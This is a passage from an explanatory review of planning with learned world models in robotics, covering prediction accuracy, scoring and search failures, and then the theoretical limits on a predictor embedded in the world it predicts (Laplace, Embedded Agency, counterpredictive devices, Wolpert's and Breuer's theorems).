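A learned model can also train a better policy than a hand-built simulator. Sharma and colleagues' policy did better on three of four real tasks than one trained in a simulator that included copies of those tasks. But when the test environment is itself a simulator, training directly in it works best. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared seven learned models on two simulated tasks, and training in any of them improved on imitation but did worse than training in the simulator. Learned models also need data from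 the robot they will be used with. *WorldSample* (2026), which mixes real practice with generated data, reports that its pretrained video model predicted poorly until the researchers adapted it to their robot.

Most of these tasks are short. The longest, Zhou and colleagues' phone-packing task, has four stages and takes about 70 seconds. When they ran the model from the start of the task, it increasingly overestimated success in the later stages, and in one replay an object disappeared. Starting rollouts from real recordings of each stage gave more accurate estimates.

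Even with accurate starting points, a policy that practised each stage in proportion to how often full rollouts reached it completed the final stage in only 4 of 18 attempts. A policy that practised all four stages equally completed the final stage in 15 of 16 attempts and succeeded on the whole task 75% of the time, compared with 30% for the imitation policy.

That 75% is the best result from five training methods, each tested 20 times, and the others ranged from 20% to 55%. The optimiser's curse also applies to picking the best of these five results. If all five policies succeeded half the time, the best would still score about 63% on average. The gap between 75% and the other results suggests a real improvement, but new trials would probably give a lower figure.

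## Why better prediction does not always give better plans

Making a model more accurate improves plans only when prediction errors limit their quality. These errors can lead search to choose a plan that scores well only because the model predicts its outcome wrongly. But a planner also needs a score that ranks predicted outcomes correctly and a search that finds good plans, and either can fail even when the predictions are accurate.

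### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that developers train a model for one objective and use it for another. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, while the planner looks for actions that bring the most reward:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i),$$

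where $s'_i$ is the state that followed $s_i$ in the recordings. Rewards do not appear in the training objective. An error about a transition that decides the task therefore counts no more than an error about one that makes no difference.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal, then used each model in the PETS planner. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that better predicted recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear relationship between reward and prediction accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states.

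On the cart task, the reward also depended on how long the model was trained. It peaked and then fell, even though the prediction error was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data. A developer who trained until the prediction error was lowest would have ended up with a worse controller than one who stopped when the reward peaked.

Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model that predicts well but leads to bad plans. They adjusted only the last layer of a trained network, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while predictions on the test data improved slightly. Because they were looking for such a model, the result shows only that one can exist. The 1,000 cart models are better evidence of what ordinary training produces.

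One remedy they tried was to give more weight to transitions close to the best trajectory. This helped when there was little training data. But a model trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner strayed into surrounding states that the model had not been trained on. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Another response to the mismatch is value equivalence, which requires only that a model give correct values. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed several kinds of solution and still considered it an unresolved question how best to learn a model.

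### Which errors change the plan

Let $J(u)$ be the true score of a plan $u$, with lower scores better, and let $\hat{J}(u)$ be the score the model predicts. The planner picks the plan $\hat{u}$ with the lowest predicted score, while the best plan is $u^*$. If the two scores never differ by more than $g$ for any plan the planner considers, then

$$J(\hat{u}) \;\le\; \hat{J}(\hat{u}) + g \;\le\; \hat{J}(u^*) + g \;\le\; J(u^*) + 2g.$$

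The middle step holds because the planner ranked $\hat{u}$ above $u^*$. Therefore $\hat{u}$ is at most $2g$ worse than $u^*$. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on this result.

Suppose that the delivery robot takes 80 seconds to force a stiff door and 60 seconds to take the detour. If each prediction is wrong by less than 10 seconds, the robot will choose the detour. If the model predicts 69 seconds for the door and 71 for the detour, both predictions are wrong by 11 seconds. The robot will then choose the door and lose 20 seconds, just under the limit of 22, which is twice the error in each prediction.

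The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because an error shared by every plan increases $g$ without changing the ranking.

A low average error on recorded data does not limit $g$, because the planner also considers plans that lead to states missing from the recordings. In You and colleagues' experiments, success rates varied by 14 percentage points among models that differed only in their random starting point, and one-step error was almost unrelated to success rate.

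The theorem takes the score $J$ as given. In the paper's set-up, $J$ is the distance between the latent state that a plan actually leads to and the latent state of the goal. If that distance poorly measures the robot's progress toward the goal, even a model with $g = 0$ can produce bad plans.

### The cross-entropy method and distance scores

Most planners that use latent states search with the cross-entropy method, which draws candidate action sequences from a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation for each action. After each round, the planner replaces these with the mean and standard deviation of the best-scoring sequences, called the elites, so the next round samples around them. After the last round, the robot executes the beginning of the mean sequence. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), for example, uses three rounds of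 100 sequences with 10 elites. With five-step rollouts, each plan then requires 1,500 predicted steps. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with three alternatives, two of which adjust the actions by following the slope of the score. It recommends the cross-entropy method both for simulated navigation and for moving objects with a real robot.

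The search can reach a solution over several rounds if sequences that make some progress get better scores, because each round then moves the distribution closer to a solution. But if all the sequences get similar scores, the elites are almost a random selection, and the next round starts from a distribution that is no better.

The score is usually a distance in latent space. Alrasheed and colleagues used

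$$J_L(\mathbf{a}) = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \Big[\, 1 - \cos\big(\hat{z}_{t+k}(\mathbf{a}),\, z_{t+L}\big) \Big],$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+k}(\mathbf{a})$ is the latent state predicted $k$ steps into the action sequence $\mathbf{a}$, $K$ is the rollout horizon, and $z_{t+L}$ is the latent state of a target picture that a demonstration reached after $L$ steps. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the score measures how close the rollout comes to the target at its nearest point. If $L$ is larger than $K$, the target lies beyond the end of the rollout.

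### How far ahead the ranking is reliable

Alrasheed and colleagues tested this score on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They used five encoders that others had trained on general images or video: V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a predictor of the effects of the arm's actions.

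Starting from moments in successful demonstrations, they compared the demonstrator's next five steps with 100 random sequences. The plannable range is the largest tested target distance at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the demonstrator's. With five-step rollouts, the range was 10 steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and 5 for the other three. These figures are averages over four tasks with doors and drawers. The demonstrations for the sixteen tasks in the main tests took 16 to 53 steps, typically about 33.

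With V-JEPA 2.1 and a target 20 steps ahead, 33% of random action sequences scored better than the demonstrator's. Chance would give 50%. On the drawer-closing task, 75% of random sequences scored better, so the score favoured the wrong actions.

A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but had the same range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended V-JEPA 2.1's range from 5 to 10 steps, but rollouts of up to 20 steps did not extend it further. In 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, the range was 0 to 5 recorded frames. V-JEPA 2's own robot model was close to chance ten frames ahead on these recordings, but it had not been trained on that robot.

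The main problem is that the scores of different action sequences become too similar as the target gets farther away. With V-JEPA 2.1, the best random sequence scored 40% below the average for a target 5 steps ahead, but only 7% below it for a target 20 steps ahead. The predictions still contained useful information. When the rollout covered all 20 steps to the target, the model could pick out the action sequence that had led there from fifteen random ones 98% of the time, compared with 34% when the rollout covered only five steps.

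### The same planner with perfect predictions

Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator to rule out prediction errors. The planner still planned five steps ahead, and it scored each plan by the true distance of the hand and the object from their target positions. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was 5 steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, the planner succeeded in 40% of attempts at the more distant target, so perfect prediction made almost no difference there.

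Scoring a short rollout by distance to the target relies on good actions soon bringing the robot closer. If the delivery robot is one metre from its destination but on the wrong side of a wall, it has to drive away from the destination to reach the door. After five steps, every good plan then scores worse than staying put. A gripper that has to move round an object before grasping it has a similar problem.

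Searching more candidates does not fix this. On three tasks where planning with the learned model always failed, searching ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 attempts.

### Longer rollouts, observations and nearer targets

Alrasheed and colleagues then compared several ways to help the planner, using V-JEPA 2.1 on all sixteen tasks. They measured computation as the number of predicted steps per plan. When they tested a thirty-step rollout against a five-step one, they cut its candidates from 100 to 17 so that both used about the same amount of computation.

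| Rollout | Observes after each step | Target | Predicted steps per plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | No | Completed task | 1,500 | 23% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Completed task | 1,500 | 30% |
| 30 steps | Yes | Completed task | 1,530 | 47% |
| 30 steps | No | Completed task | 9,000 | 36% |
| 30 steps | Yes | Completed task | 9,000 | 52% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Demonstration, 5 steps ahead | 1,500 | 76% |

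For the same computation, looking further ahead raised success more than twice as much as observing after each step. Observation corrects the planner's estimate of where the arm is now, but a short rollout doesn't reach far enough to show which actions lead to a distant goal. Observation raised success by 16 points with thirty-step rollouts, compared with 7 points with short ones.

Nearby targets, or subgoals, helped most, but they came from a demonstration of the same task with the objects in the same places. A robot that had such a demonstration could often just copy it. In a smaller comparison, an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the planner still needed a working model. Finding good subgoals without a demonstration remains an open problem.

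The longer rollout also helped less when the goal picture was less exact. When the picture showed the completed task from another attempt, in which the objects could be in different places, success rose only from 25% to 32% with six times the computation.

### When latent distance stops tracking real distance

LeWorldModel is a small JEPA model, released in 2026, whose encoder and predictor are trained together. One of its tests is TwoRoom, where a dot moves around a square arena divided by a wall with one door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the model and compared three trained versions on 50 goals at each distance. An error of 1 in the table means that the model's predictions are no more accurate than assuming nothing moves.

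| Version | One-step error | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original developers' weights | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

More accurate versions of the world model did better on nearby goals. On distant goals, the least accurate version did best by far and the version with intermediate accuracy did worst, so performance did not simply fall as accuracy rose. The versions also differ in how many past frames they receive and how they represent actions, so accuracy may not be the cause of these differences.

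Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, looked for the cause in the corrected version. Even 75 steps ahead, its prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming nothing had moved, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The planner's score was the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. Singh compared latent distances with real distances in the arena, which is about 192 units across.

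| Real distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units from the goal, latent distance hardly changes, and beyond about 120 it starts to fall. A planner far from its goal can therefore improve its score by moving further away. Of the 37 failed attempts, 26 ended further from the goal than they began, which fits this explanation. The original developers' weights had the same fault.

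A linear probe could recover the dot's position from the latent state almost perfectly. Singh therefore changed only the score and kept the same encoder and predictor. Measuring the straight-line distance between positions recovered by the probe raised success on distant goals from 26% to 88%. A small additional network that estimated the number of steps between two pictures raised it to 98%. That network learned only from how many frames apart pictures were in the recordings.

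### Reachability and proximity

Suppose a planner knew the exact number of steps $D(s)$ needed to reach the goal from any state $s$. In a world without randomness, $D$ satisfies

$$D(s) = 1 + \min_a D(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Some action always reduces the count by one, so the planner would only have to look one step ahead. Straight-line distance has no such property. At a wall, every step towards the door may increase it, and only a rollout long enough to go through the door and out the other side will show that the route is worthwhile.

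Singh's step-counting network partly learned to account for the wall. For pairs of points the same real distance apart, its estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them. Squared latent distance was 4% lower for pairs separated by the wall, and straight-line distance is unaffected by it. The network's estimates were off by about 13 frames on average, so the planner still needed its rollouts.

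Singh concludes that the step counter did better than straight-line distance because it accounts for the wall. The argument for reachability is sound, but this evidence is weak, because the difference between 98% and 88% is five goals out of 50 and could be chance. Singh's earlier test, which matched goals by distance, also gave unstable results. One version reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of those across the wall. The figures were 75% and 62% after a correction to the scale of its actions, and 15% and 21% for the corrected version. Most of the improvement in TwoRoom came from replacing a score that stopped increasing with distance, and straight-line distance was enough for that.

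### Why the repair did worse on the original weights

With the original developers' weights, straight-line distance raised success on distant goals from 14% to 70%, but the step-counting network raised it only to 34%. Singh's explanation is that the network was trained on latent states of real pictures, while the planner applied it to predicted ones. Using predicted states increased the network's average error by 74% with the original weights, whose predictions are less accurate, and by 3% with Singh's corrected version.

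Training the network on predicted states as well reduced that increase to 11%, and the 34% was measured after this change. The network's average error was then about 8 frames, lower than that of the network that reached 98% on the other version, so the measured error does not fully explain the poor plans. Singh measured the error on recorded actions, and the search may have led to predicted states where the network was much less accurate. A linear probe is less likely to be wildly wrong on such states.

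Both papers are preprints by one independent researcher, and they cover one toy environment with one training run per version. The test with distant goals is also unusual. LeWorldModel's paper and its published code specify different goal distances, and the developers' own weights came close to their reported success rate of about 87% only when goals were 25 steps away. In the recordings, goals exactly 100 steps away exist only in episodes that ran out of time, and the program that collected the data failed in nearly all of those. The results show that a good model can get a bad score, but not how often this happens.

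### When the search finds no good plan

Scoring plans accurately does not help if the search never tries one that works. If one random sequence in 1,000 reaches the goal, a round of 300 sequences will include none that do 74% of the time.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the true dynamics, keeping the encoder, the search and the latent-distance score the same. Success fell slightly in TwoRoom, from 87.7% to 85.5%, but rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a task in which an arm pushes a block. In 86 of the 87 failures in TwoRoom and 127 of the 139 on the block task, none of the recorded candidate plans would have reached the goal. When at least one would have, the score almost always ranked a successful plan first.

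In the same environment, Gao and colleagues conclude that search limited planning, while Singh concludes that the score did. The distance to the goals may explain the difference. The 87.7% success rate is close to the rates Singh found for goals 25 steps away, where latent distance still works fairly well as a score.

The candidate counts can't fully separate the two causes either. When at least one recorded candidate reached the goal, about 94% of the recorded candidates did, which suggests that the search had narrowed to similar plans before they were recorded. A misleading score could also have narrowed the search to bad plans.

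In a cleaner test, Gao and colleagues kept the learned predictor and the score the same but started the search from the actions in a similar demonstration instead of from zero. Success rose to 98.2% in TwoRoom and 88.3% on the block task. On a task in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, the same change reduced success from 83.2% to 64.8%, so a poor starting point can be worse than starting from zero.

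A trained policy can also generate candidate action sequences. Alrasheed and colleagues used a vision-language-action policy to generate eight at each step, then chose among them using the world model and subgoals from demonstrations. Success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed close to zero because the policy rarely generated a useful sequence.

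### When accuracy matters again

Prediction errors start to matter once the score and the search no longer limit performance. With five-step rollouts and targets 5 steps ahead, planning with the simulator succeeded in 92% of attempts and planning with the learned model in 76%. Their success rates had been almost equal with targets 20 steps ahead.

Alrasheed and colleagues found the same pattern on eight harder tasks with targets 20 steps ahead. With five-step rollouts, planning succeeded in 17% of attempts with the learned model and 4% with the simulator. When rollouts were long enough to reach the target, with the same total computation, it succeeded in 29% with the learned model and 46% with the simulator. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since the simulator's planner scored rollouts using true positions and the learned model's planner used latent states.

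The TwoRoom results suggest the same. With straight-line distance as the score, Singh's more accurate version reached 88% of distant goals, compared with 70% for the original weights. Singh goes further and says that the most accurate predictor becomes the best planner under a sound score. But Singh never tested the least accurate version with the new score, and it had reached 80% with the old one.

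Accuracy also matters more when the alternatives are good. Almost any model can rank a demonstrator's actions above random ones if the rollout reaches the target. Alrasheed and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing the demonstrator's actions with slightly altered copies. In 20-step rollouts, 13% of the copies scored better than the original with V-JEPA 2.1, and 35% did with VideoPrism. A planner faces this harder choice in its last rounds of search, when the remaining candidates are similar.

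How much predictive power is useful therefore depends on the task. Terver and colleagues found that a 6-layer predictor trained on two-step rollouts worked best for simulated navigation, while a 12-layer predictor trained on six-step rollouts worked best for manipulating objects with a real robot. Developers can test whether a better predictor would help by replacing it with the true dynamics, but this requires a simulator of the task, which developers of real robots often lack.

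## Why a predictor inside the world cannot predict all of it

A planner that uses a simulator instead of a learned model makes no prediction errors, because the simulator runs on a computer outside the simulated world. But a real robot's computer, memory and predictions are all physical parts of the building it works in.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate well enough. Whether this is possible depends on whether the intellect is part of the world it predicts. An external predictor is outside the world and has no effect on it, while an embedded predictor is a physical part of it. An embedded predictor therefore has to fit inside the world it predicts, and its predictions are events in that world, with causes and effects.

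### A model smaller than the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to model himself because he isn't in it. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than that world and can't store an accurate, fully detailed model of it.

A predictor that is only part of a finite world has fewer possible states than the whole world, so it can't have a different record for every state of that world. Suppose a world consists of ten switches, each on or off, and six of them make up the predictor. The world has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states, and the predictor has $2^6 = 64$. The predictor can record the other four switches, but each of its 64 records has to cover 16 states of the whole world on average.

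Compression helps if the world is orderly. If all 1,000 doors in a building lock at six, one rule can replace 1,000 separate entries. But no code shortens every possible state. Fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ descriptions have at most $n-k$ bits, so a code can shorten fewer than one in $2^{k-1}$ of all $n$-bit states by $k$ bits or more. For a saving of 10 bits, that is fewer than one state in 512. Real buildings are far more orderly than random states, so compression works much better on them, but nothing guarantees that a description of the whole world can be compressed enough to fit inside one part of it.

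A program can contain a complete description of its own code, so a predictor can describe itself. Programmers call this technique quining, and Demski and Garrabrant use it to write an agent and a world whose programs refer to each other. But even if the world's rules have a short description, the predictor must still apply them. Suppose a computer simulates the whole world step by step, including itself, at twice the world's speed. After one hour, the simulation has reached the second hour, the simulation inside it has reached the fourth, the one inside that has reached the eighth, and so on. Unless the world starts to repeat itself, a finite computer can't hold all these different states.

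A model can predict some parts of the world without simulating every step, such as where the hands of a clock will be in a year. It can also leave out details. The size argument limits how much a model can contain in total, but it doesn't exclude any particular fact, so the delivery robot can store whether a door is locked even though it can't track every atom in the door.

Leaving parts of the world out of a model makes learning less reliable. In Bayesian learning, an agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence towards those that best predict its observations. Many guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent, which is part of the world it models, can't include the true world among its hypotheses, so those guarantees don't apply.

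Suppose a door opens at random on half of all pushes, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of opening is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. The robot starts with equal confidence in both. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 55 successes and 45 failures, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in favour of a hypothesis that is false. A later run of failures could make the robot equally sure of the other hypothesis, which is also false.

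A model that includes the agent raises a different problem. A planner has to compare what would happen if it took different actions, but a complete model of the world may already settle which action it will take. If the model gives pushing the door a probability of zero, the usual formula for the chance that a push would open it,

$$P(\text{opens} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{P(\text{opens and push})}{P(\text{push})} = \frac{0}{0},$$

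has no value.

Demski and Garrabrant show that logical proof doesn't avoid this difficulty. They describe an agent that can take either 5 or 10 dollars and searches for proofs about how much each choice would pay. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the 10. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing". It would then take the 5. The second part of the statement would be true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that such a statement has a proof, so an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the 5.

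Most planners avoid having to predict their own choices by leaving themselves out of the model. The transition function treats the action as an input from outside the world, as if the robot were playing a video game. This works as long as nothing else in the world depends on how the robot makes its choice.

### A device that defies its forecast

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Building such a box takes only a few lines of code and no randomness.

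Suppose the world is deterministic, meaning that its laws and its state at one moment fix everything later. A predictor that knew the laws and the state should be able to work out which light the box will flash. Yet whichever colour it feeds into the box, its prediction will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

In 1950, Karl Popper made a similar point about the limits of prediction in classical physics. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay later stressed that anyone who predicts a person's choice has to keep the prediction from that person. In 1965, Michael Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. But the box isn't human and follows a fixed rule, so a freedom that only people have can't explain the limit.

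Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits Rummens and Cuypers (2010) with emphasising that the paradox arises only if the prediction is a physical event in the world. Let $U_0$ be the state of the world at the start, let $P$ be the colour the predictor feeds into the box, and let $A$ be the colour the box flashes, with 0 for red and 1 for green. In a deterministic world the starting state fixes both:

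$$P = g(U_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A = h(U_0).$$

A predictor outside the world calculates the outcome from the starting state, as $h(U_0)$, and is always right. A predictor inside the world is right only if its prediction $P$ equals the outcome $A$, and the starting state has already fixed both. The two can be equal for many systems, but an embedded predictor is always wrong about the box because the box's outcome is $A = 1 - P$.

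Suppose the predictor enters "red" whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The box then flashes green. An external predictor could have foreseen both events, and so can the embedded predictor. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the embedded predictor can calculate the correct answer and store it in its memory, where the answer is both physical and true. It can't reveal the answer to the box without making it false. So being part of the world isn't enough to make a prediction fail, but a prediction does fail if it reaches something that acts against it.

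### Undecidability, missing information or plain contradiction

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the root of the paradox is undecidability, which means that no general method can answer every question of a certain kind. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

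The second program resembles the box, but Rummens disputes that undecidability explains the paradox. He accepts that it is essential in an example Gijsbers constructed, but objects that other examples are fully decidable. The box supports his objection, because it has only two possible inputs and anyone who knows which one it will receive can tell what it will do. The difficulty with the box lies in announcing the answer, whereas Turing's proof rules out a general method for finding it.

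Ismael looks for the explanation in what an embedded predictor can know. A predictor that knew the total state of a deterministic world would in effect have information from the future, and feeding that information into the box would be like sending a message back in time. She compares this to the philosopher John Earman's example of a rocket that can fire a probe into the past. The rocket fires the probe unless it has already detected the probe's return, so it seems to fire the probe only if it doesn't.

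Ismael argues that physics prevents a predictor inside the world from ever having enough information to determine what will happen next. In Newton's physics, no list of past events is enough to determine the next one, because a body that isn't on the list could exert a force and change the outcome. The predictor would also have to know that its list is complete, and observing more events can't establish that.

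In special relativity, the speed of light limits prediction. Suppose a predictor forecasts one second ahead. During that second, light travels about 300,000 km, so influences can arrive from regions the predictor could not have seen when it made the forecast. Information about earlier times doesn't remove the limit, because at every earlier time the region that can affect the outcome extends about 300,000 km further in every direction than the region from which signals have reached the predictor. In the abstract of a later talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), Ismael goes further and says that no physical theory could allow Laplace's intellect to exist inside the world.

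Dorst answers that a lucky guess could take the place of knowledge. A predictor could collect facts about the Newtonian world and correctly guess that its list is complete. Its calculation should then give the correct colour, but the box would still show a different one. Dorst also imagines a finite grid world with clearly marked edges, where an agent could visit every cell and work out the whole state at some past moment. The size argument rules this out for most states of such a grid, but not for an orderly state with a short description.

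Ismael's argument also requires the total state of the universe, which nobody needs to predict a box with two lights. Someone who has the box's wiring diagram and knows what prediction it will receive can say which light will flash, barring outside interference such as a power cut. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that an embedded predictor could foresee everything, but it doesn't explain why a well-informed predictor fails on the box.

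Garrett and Joaquin (2021) give a simpler answer in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*. They imagine someone who claims to predict correctly that you will eat eggs tomorrow, and adds that you will hear the prediction and therefore not eat them. The claim contradicts itself, whatever the laws of physics and however much the speaker knows. In the same way, a prediction can't both reach a working box and be correct. Dorst accepts that this is logically impossible but would prefer a deeper explanation. He proposes that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including the box acting contrary to the prediction, so a predictor that the box has proved wrong can't have known the true laws. He acknowledges that this requires a view of time on which future events don't yet exist. Garrett and Joaquin's answer is enough for the question of what a predictor can foresee.

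### The sealed envelope

If a prediction fails because it is disclosed, keeping it secret should prevent the failure. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests that Alice could write down her prediction of Bob's choice, seal it in an envelope and let Bob open it after he has chosen. She could also send a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that Bob can't read until she releases the key. If her predictions were reliably correct, Aaronson thinks, seeing them afterwards would probably change how Bob sees himself as much as hearing them in advance.

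Alice also doesn't need vastly more computing power than Bob. Aaronson points out that a program taking about $n^{2.0001}$ steps can simulate any program that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of length $n$. For an input of a million symbols, that is only 0.14% more steps, leaving constant factors aside. Her ability to predict Bob therefore depends mainly on whether she can get enough information about him without disturbing him too much, which Aaronson regards as an open question for physics.

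Sealing the prediction in an envelope keeps it secret only if Bob can't work it out for himself. In Scriven's version of the paradox, nobody reveals the prediction, but the person choosing has the same information as the predictor, repeats the calculation and does the opposite of the result. Here it matters who calculates faster. Rummens adds that a predictor may also reveal its prediction by acting on it when dealing with the person. If Alice predicts that Bob will take the lift and reserves it for him, he can infer her prediction from the reservation.

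### Wolpert's theorems

The physicist David Wolpert reached related limits without a device that reads the forecast. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) both describe a predictor by two functions.

Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the world, from beginning to end. The set-up function $X(u)$ describes how someone has prepared a prediction device in history $u$, including the question it must answer and any information it receives. The answer function $Y(u)$ gives the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be the quantity the device should predict, such as tomorrow's weather.

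The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$ of $\Gamma$, some set-up $x$ guarantees a correct answer to "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?". This means that in every history $u$ where $X(u) = x$, the answer $Y(u)$ is 1 if $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$ and −1 otherwise.

Applied to a door, Wolpert's smallest example has only three possible histories.

| History | Question in the set-up | Answer | Door at noon |
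|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Will it be open? | Yes | Open |
| $b$ | Will it be shut? | No | Open |
| $c$ | Will it be open? | No | Shut |

The device infers the door's position because its answer to either question is right in every history where it receives that question. Wolpert's definition is lenient because it counts the answer "no" in history $b$ as correct, even though a display stuck on "no" would give the same answer. This makes his negative results stronger, because they apply even to devices that may be right by accident.

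His first result is that every device fails to infer some quantity. Let $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer. To say correctly whether that answer is no, the device would need a set-up in which $Y(u) = 1$ exactly when $Y(u) = -1$, and no history can satisfy this.

The question can also be about the rest of the world. Suppose the world is deterministic and the device answers at 11 o'clock. Each possible state of the world in which the device answers yes at 11 leads to one state at noon, and these noon states form a set. Before 11, we ask the device whether the world at noon will be outside this set. If it answers yes, it is wrong, because the world will be inside the set. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because the world will be outside the set, as long as different states never evolve into the same one.

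The device would still be wrong even if someone wrote the correct answer into its program or let it answer after noon. Laplace could not fix this by building a second device to cover the first one's failures and a third to choose between them, because the three together form a single device, and the theorem applies to that too.

Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if someone can set them up independently, so that every combination of their set-ups occurs in some history. In his second result, he proves that two such devices can't both infer each other's answers.

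1. The first device has a set-up $x_1$ that makes it answer correctly whether the second says yes, so that $Y_1 = Y_2$.
2. The second device has a set-up $x_2$ that makes it answer correctly whether the first says no, so that $Y_2 = -Y_1$.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both set-ups. In that history $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible for an answer of 1 or −1.

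In any history where both devices receive these questions, exactly one of them is right. The first is right if their answers agree, and the second is right if they differ. Their average accuracy on these questions is therefore 50 percent, no better than expected from coin tosses, however well each device predicts anything else. One of the devices can still infer the other. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

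Neither proof relies on the laws of physics, the growth of errors or the speed of calculation. Both apply even if the world has only a few possible histories and no chaos, and even if the devices have unlimited computing power. Wolpert's limits arise because the device's answer and the quantity it predicts belong to the same history, so better measurements, which can extend a forecast of a chaotic system, do not remove them.

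The theorems limit prediction less than their generality suggests. The first proves only that for each device there is at least one quantity it cannot infer. The proof uses a question about the device's own answer, which its users seldom need to predict. The second matters more because it applies whenever two predictors, such as two share traders, try to predict each other. Wolpert also proves that for every quantity there is some device that can infer it. The theorems therefore do not make any fact unpredictable to all devices, although a device that exists mathematically may be impossible to build.

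### What an observer can know about the present

To predict everything, a predictor would need to know the present state of everything, including itself. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The theorem holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or randomly.

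The basic reason is that an observer has to store the result of a measurement in its own physical state. Suppose the building could be in either of two states, which are identical inside the robot but differ in the position of a bolt two floors away. The robot's memory is the same in both, so it can't tell them apart at that moment. It can drive upstairs and look, but by then its own state has changed, and something elsewhere may have changed too.

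A bigger memory would let the robot record more of the building, but the robot would still fail to distinguish some states as long as anything outside it could vary while the robot stayed the same. An observer outside the building doesn't face this limit when measuring the building. Breuer's theorem doesn't rule out the robot measuring one bolt accurately, because that requires distinguishing only two groups of states, those with the bolt open and those with it closed.

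### Predicting things that do not respond

Most things people want to predict are barely affected by the prediction. An astronomer's computer pulls on Jupiter by gravity, so its calculations slightly affect the planet's orbit. But a 1 kg computer would move Jupiter by far less than the width of an atom in a century, so the astronomer can ignore the effect and predict the planet's position as if from outside the world.

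A predictor can also take its own influence into account if the world responds to it in a regular way. Wolpert criticises earlier writers for claiming that a forecast can never allow for the effects of someone learning it, and points to control engineering, where such calculations are routine. A heating controller that predicts a room's temperature at eight o'clock has to include the heat it will supply. It can do so because making the forecast doesn't cause the room to cool down.

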